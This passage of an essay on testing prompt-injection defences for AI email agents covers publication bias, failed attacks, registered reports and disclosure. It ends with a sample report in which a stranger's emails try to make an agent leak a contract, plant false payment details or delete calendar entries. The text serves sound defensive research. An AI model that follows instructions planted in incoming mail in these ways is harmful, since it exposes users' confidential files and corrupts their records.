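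Publishing these tools could also help criminals. Ma and colleagues have released their search software and a library of finished attacks on named defences. The software probably gives criminals little they couldn't build themselves, since it relies on commercial models and a method described in many papers. It also helps defenders who have no security team. A finished attack on a product in current use is more dangerous because it takes no skill to copy. Testers could publish the software and scoring code at once, and hold back working attacks until the developer has had time to respond. Gray Swan similarly published its scenarios and scoring system but only a small sample of attacks.

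### Who should run the test

Developers should test their own defences first, because they know the design and can fix a weakness before anyone depends on it. But they have an interest in a good result, and calling a test adaptive doesn't remove that interest. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 Tramèr and others broke thirteen image defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Those developers may have been honest and still missed the weaknesses, because it is hard to keep attacking a defence after it has survived every idea you had while building it.

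Independent testers have more reason to keep trying to break a defence, but they can make it look weaker than it is by installing it wrongly or using it for a task it wasn't designed for. Some also have interests of their own, such as a competing product to sell or a paper that would be easier to publish if the defence broke.

Anti-malware testing offers a precedent for managing these conflicts. Vendors and testers set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization in 2008, after years of arguments about whether product tests were fair. Its testing standard calls for testers to tell vendors their plans in advance and let them comment on the results. Similarly, an agent's developer could confirm that the tester had installed the defence correctly and add a reply to the published report, but would not be able to block the report or see the attacks beforehand.

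Malware testing is only a partial precedent, because malware testers can collect samples that criminals already use, while a tester of a new agent usually has to invent the attacks. An unskilled tester could therefore pass a weak defence in good faith. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI are well placed to do better because they hold Gray Swan's full competition data. They can test a new model against attacks its developer hasn't seen, then search for new ones.

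## Reporting defences that fail and attacks that fail

A company that re-tests its email filter may find that the filter does nothing, or that a month of serious attacks never extracted a contract. Either finding would help other developers, but researchers in many fields leave such negative results unpublished. The published results can then mislead readers, even if every number is correct.

### What goes missing

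If nobody reports that a defence didn't help, other teams will build it again and companies may keep it in their products.

When researchers don't report failed attacks, readers can't tell a defence that survived a month of attacks from one that nobody has attacked, since neither has a published break. Average attack success rates also come out too high because they leave out the failures.

Another team may also fail to replicate a published result. Suppose a paper reports that a filter cut attack success from 40% to 10%, but a second team finds a cut only to 35%. If the second team doesn't publish its result, developers will keep relying on the first figure. Even a public correction may not stop them. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point to a sample of 120 retracted computer science papers that other researchers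 cited 672 times after the retractions.

Medical researchers can estimate how many negative results go unpublished. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. Calculating these figures requires a list of trials that includes the unpublished ones. AI security has no such list, so nobody knows how many failed attacks or useless filters have gone unreported.

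Many of these results never reach a reviewer. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding that about two thirds of the null results from one set of US-funded experiments had not been written up. The paper also describes a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline.

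### Twenty teams and one published result

Suppose 20 teams attack the same defence, each on 100 test cases, and every team's attack has a true success rate of 5%. Through luck alone, the highest measured rate will be 9% on average, and there is a 44% chance that at least one team will measure 10% or more. If only the team with the highest rate publishes, readers will think the defence is weaker than it is.

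Selective reporting can also make a defence look stronger than it is. A developer might try 20 versions of a defence that are all equally good, test each on 100 cases and publish only the best score. If the true attack success rate is again 5%, the published figure will be about 1% on average.

| Cases in each test | True attack success | Average of the highest of 20 results | Average of the lowest of 20 results |
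|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6% | 4% |

Two honest papers on equally secure defences could therefore report 9% and 1%. Larger tests narrow the gap but don't close it.

Publishing the highest attack success rate can be justified. If the 20 teams used different attacks, one may really be better than the others, and the developer should worry about that one. To find out, the winning team can run its attack again on new cases. If the team was lucky, the rate will fall back towards 5%. The developer should likewise test the best version of the defence on new cases, and both should disclose how many attacks or versions they tried.

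### No effect, or too few cases to tell

A small test can miss a large benefit. Suppose a company tests an email filter, and attacks succeed in eight of 20 inboxes without it and seven of 20 others with it. The filter seems to have reduced the attack success rate by five percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of 25 points to a reduction of 35, so the filter could be harmful, useless or very good.

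With 2,000 inboxes in each group and success rates of 40% and 39%, the interval would run from an increase of two points to a reduction of four. If the company had decided beforehand that the filter was worth its delay only if it cut attack success by at least ten points, this test would rule out a cut that large, and the company could report that the filter has no useful effect. After the small test, it could report only that it had too few cases to tell. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the two findings would look alike in a report that gave only the significance test.

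Lee proposes a similar classification for failed research in general. The small test would be a methodological failure because its sample was too small, and the large test would be a substantive null result. Lee's remaining category covers ambiguous cases, such as when a filter did nothing but the tester may have installed it wrongly.

The small test is still worth recording because someone could combine it with other small tests of the same filter and get a clear answer. This would work only if the testers had published all of them, since combining only those that found a benefit would repeat the problem of the 20 versions.

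### What makes a failed attack informative

When an attack on a defence fails, the attacker should show that the same method works on the undefended agent. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control. Without one, the failure may only mean that the attack is weak, as with Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack on Progent.

The report should also state the attack budget and why the attacker stopped. "We could not break it" might describe an afternoon spent trying ten stock messages or a month of automated search. The attacker might have run out of money or ideas, or just moved to an easier target, as contestants in public competitions can.

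Logs of what the attacker tried let readers see where the attacks failed. Suppose an attacker sends 5,000 messages to an agent whose software blocks mail to unknown addresses. If the agent tried to forward a contract 700 times and the software blocked every attempt, that is good evidence that the software works. If the agent never tried, the software had nothing to block, and a better-worded message might expose a bug in it.

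When no attacks succeed, the report needs an upper bound on the attack success rate. For n independent cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. This bound applies only to the attacker and budget tested.

### Registering a test in advance

Researchers who preregister a study file a dated copy of their hypothesis, method and planned analysis before they collect data. Readers can then check whether the published test matches the plan. But the researchers can still choose not to publish an unwelcome result, and a journal can still reject it.

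Registered reports address the journal's part of the problem. Reviewers assess the study plan, and if they approve it, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

The evidence that this changes what gets published comes mostly from psychology. *Preregistration in practice* describes a comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, versus 96% of ordinary papers. Two other comparisons found smaller gaps between preregistered and other studies (48% versus 66%, and 64% versus 79%). Both counted registered reports as preregistered studies, so preregistration alone may have had even less effect.

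*Registered reports* provides a check by examining research on alleged powers such as extrasensory perception. If these powers don't exist, about 5% of statistical tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The share was 8.4% in 25 registered reports, which is compatible with 5%, and 28.4% in 35 other papers.

Registered reports don't seem to be lower in quality than ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any of 19 criteria, including novelty. However, researchers choose which format to use, and some may pick registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would explain part of the difference in positive results.

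Security research has a small version of this system. The fuzzing workshop held with NDSS, one of the four leading security conferences, reviews plans for experiments, which the researchers then carry out for a software engineering journal. NDSS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 allows negative results but asks researchers to analyse the reasons for them. The workshop's programme, *FUZZING'26*, lists eight registered reports, including one about a defence that is meant to thwart fuzzers by suppressing the memory errors they look for. These reports are plans, so they can't yet show whether the system gets more failed defences published.

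An adaptive attack is harder to register in advance than a psychology experiment, because the attacker chooses each message after seeing how the agent responded to the last one. The plan can still set the attacker's goals and budget, the test cases and the stopping rule. The fuzzing workshop lets researchers depart from their plans if they explain why. Agent researchers would need the same freedom, since a company might withdraw the model between the review and the test.

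### Replication papers

Replications are rare even where conferences ask for them. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (Mack, Berens et al., 2026) searched 13 venues for replications of studies on how people deal with security and privacy, and found 24 published over ten years. SOUPS, a symposium that has encouraged replications since 2016, published 11 of them, which suggests that encouragement helps. But CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, published six, although its call for privacy and security papers never mentioned replications. One researcher, Matthew Smith, co-wrote eight of the 24, so a single enthusiastic group may matter as much as any call for papers.

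None of the 24 was an exact replication, and about two thirds changed more than one aspect of the original study. A replication with such changes is more useful if it succeeds, because the finding holds in new conditions, but harder to explain if it fails. For example, a team might re-test a filter with a new model and a stronger attacker, and find that attacks succeed twice as often. To learn which change was responsible, the team would also have to run the old attacker on the new model. Mack and colleagues found replications much easier to interpret when the researchers had included a table of differences from the original.

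When Mack and colleagues asked researchers why they had carried out replications, they cited available materials and saved effort as often as wanting to see whether a finding still held. Releasing working code for an attack may therefore make others more likely to re-test the result.

In *Position Paper* (2026), Schmüser and colleagues discuss whether research on the human side of security is already in a replication crisis. They call for better data sharing and more recognition of replications as scientific contributions. According to Mack and colleagues, Schmüser's team identified 14 replications, many of which did not confirm the original findings. We can't infer from this how many published findings are wrong, because researchers often replicate studies they doubt. The search also missed 13 of Mack and colleagues' 24 papers, apparently because it covered only titles. A developer checking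 whether anyone has re-tested a filter could miss a replication just as easily.

Machine-learning researchers recently gained a more prominent venue for reproducibility studies. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which had run since 2018, would become an official conference track. Participants must first get their paper accepted by the journal TMLR, and the NeurIPS proceedings do not include the papers.

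### Venues for negative results

The security workshop LASER began in 2012 as an outlet for research with a valid hypothesis and methods but a negative result. By 2023, its organisers were inviting researchers to discuss the experiments in papers that major conferences had already accepted, as ACSAC's *Learning from Authoritative Security Experiment Results (LASER) Workshop* explains. That may improve how researchers run experiments, but it does little to help those whose negative results no major conference would accept.

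Venues in other fields still invite negative results. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which covers language technology, reached its seventh edition in 2026. It welcomes evidence that part of a published system contributes less than its developers reported. It also asks authors to name the paper with the original positive result, so that both sides can discuss the failure. AI security would benefit from this, because a defence's developers could point out an installation mistake before anyone treated the failure as settled. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for SPS, a conference on usable security, also invites insignificant results and reports of failed studies.

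NeurIPS (2026) went further and made "Negative Results" one of five types of paper in its main track. But its reviewing guidelines require such a result to be surprising and to change how researchers address an important question. Nasr and colleagues' re-test of twelve defences might have qualified. A careful finding that an obscure filter adds nothing probably wouldn't, and neither would a failed attack on a defence most people already trusted.

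These requirements make sense for a crowded conference, but they add another round of selection to the published results. Zhang argued that novelty is easier to find in attacks than in defences. A demand for surprise could have a similar effect, since breaking a trusted defence is more surprising than failing to break it. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) recommends that committees not reject a novel attack just because the measured risk is low. This would help researchers report modest success rates honestly, but not those whose familiar attacks failed. Routine failures need an outlet that takes less work than a conference paper, such as a public database of short reports or an appendix to a related paper.

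### A record of every run

Keita and Homan want conferences to require "nonrepudiable" results, meaning results tied to a record that the researchers can't later alter or deny. Their tool, K-Veritas, records a program's code, output and use of the computer as it runs. An outside service then signs a digital fingerprint of the record, so anyone can detect later changes.

For negative results, the most useful part of a K-Veritas record is the count of runs. It includes failed and interrupted runs, and the record also shows how many runs the researchers kept. If a developer tested 20 versions of a filter and reported one, the count would include the unreported tests. K-Veritas can also log an agent's actions, which could help an attacker prove that thousands of messages reached the agent and failed.

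The record has gaps, most of which Keita and Homan acknowledge. Researchers can make trial runs without the tool and switch it on only for the run they want. The signature doesn't show that a test was good, so a weak attack would still get a valid record. The record also wouldn't help with the 20 teams, because each team's record could be complete while 19 of the teams published nothing. Preregistering every test in one public database would address that better. Keita and Homan built the tool themselves and offer no evidence that it reduces selective reporting.

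### Weak attacks, reviewers' time and disclosure

A company could report many failed attacks that were never likely to work and present them as proof of safety. Weighing each failure by the attacker's strength guards against this. Suppose a defence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an expert attacker breaks 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. If the expert fails, the chance that the defence is strong rises from 50% to 90%. If the attacker is instead a beginner who breaks 10% of weak defences and no strong ones, a failure raises that chance only to 53%. Twenty beginners who use the same stock messages provide little more evidence than one. Real testers won't know these percentages, but a positive control and a stated budget help readers tell an expert from a beginner.

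Reviewers also have little time. Lee reports that submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and warns that a flood of low-effort failure reports could be worse than the current lack of them. Registered reports add a second round of review. Short structured reports would take less time to review, and an editor could reject any without a baseline or a budget before sending them to reviewers. Lee argues that language models now make it practical to search large collections of failures. That is plausible, but better search would not make the reports more reliable.

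Disclosure is a harder problem because the log of a failed attack may contain near misses that a criminal could improve, and attackers can learn where to try from a report that a product's filter doesn't work. Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, quote one leading security conference's view that researchers should normally warn the affected company 45 to 90 days before publication. They add that in some cases researchers should withhold results until someone has mitigated the problem.

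Delaying publication works well for a software bug but less well for a model's tendency to follow instructions planted in text, which the company may be unable to fix in 90 days. Even if testers withhold the attack messages, users need to know that a filter adds no protection, because they may be relying on it to protect confidential files. An attacker could discover that the filter doesn't work by sending a few emails.

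### A one-page report

The template describes an invented defence for an email agent. Ordinary code blocks any message to an address that isn't in the user's contacts, and the agent can't edit the contacts. Testing three attacker goals gives three different verdicts, and the report includes all of them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The contacts rule reduces successful attacks by a stranger who can send email to the user |
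| Versions and dates | Hosted model of 14 October 2026; rule version 1.2; tested 2–9 November 2026 |
| Plan | Filed on 26 October, before testing; no changes |
| Smallest useful reduction | 10 percentage points, chosen in advance |
| Attacker and budget | Automated search that knows the rule; up to 50 messages per inbox, with and without the rule; no human attackers |
| Goal 1: send a contract to the stranger | Without the rule: 180 of 300 inboxes. With it: 0 of 300. Upper bound: about 1%. Verdict: the attack failed |
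| Goal 2: put false payment details in a summary | Without: 135 of 300. With: 132 of 300. Reduction: 1 point (95% interval −4 to 6). Verdict: no useful effect |
| Goal 3: delete a calendar entry | Without: 6 of 20. With: 4 of 20. Reduction: 10 points (95% interval −14 to 34). Verdict: too few cases to tell |
| Where goal 1 failed | The attacker sent 15,000 messages; the agent tried to send the contract 2,100 times, and the rule blocked every attempt |
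| Scoring | Code compares outgoing mail with the contract; a person reads every message that left the system |
| Useful work | 240 of 300 clean tasks completed without the rule, 216 with it; the rule blocked 21 legitimate messages |
| Everything tried | Four versions of the rule on 100 practice inboxes; the best one then faced new inboxes |
| Differences from earlier tests | None to compare; this is the first test |
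| Released and withheld | Released: counts, scoring code and results for each inbox. Withheld for 90 days: attack messages |
| Who ran the test | The rule's developer; no outsider has repeated it |
| Repeat when | The model, the agent's tools or the rule changes |
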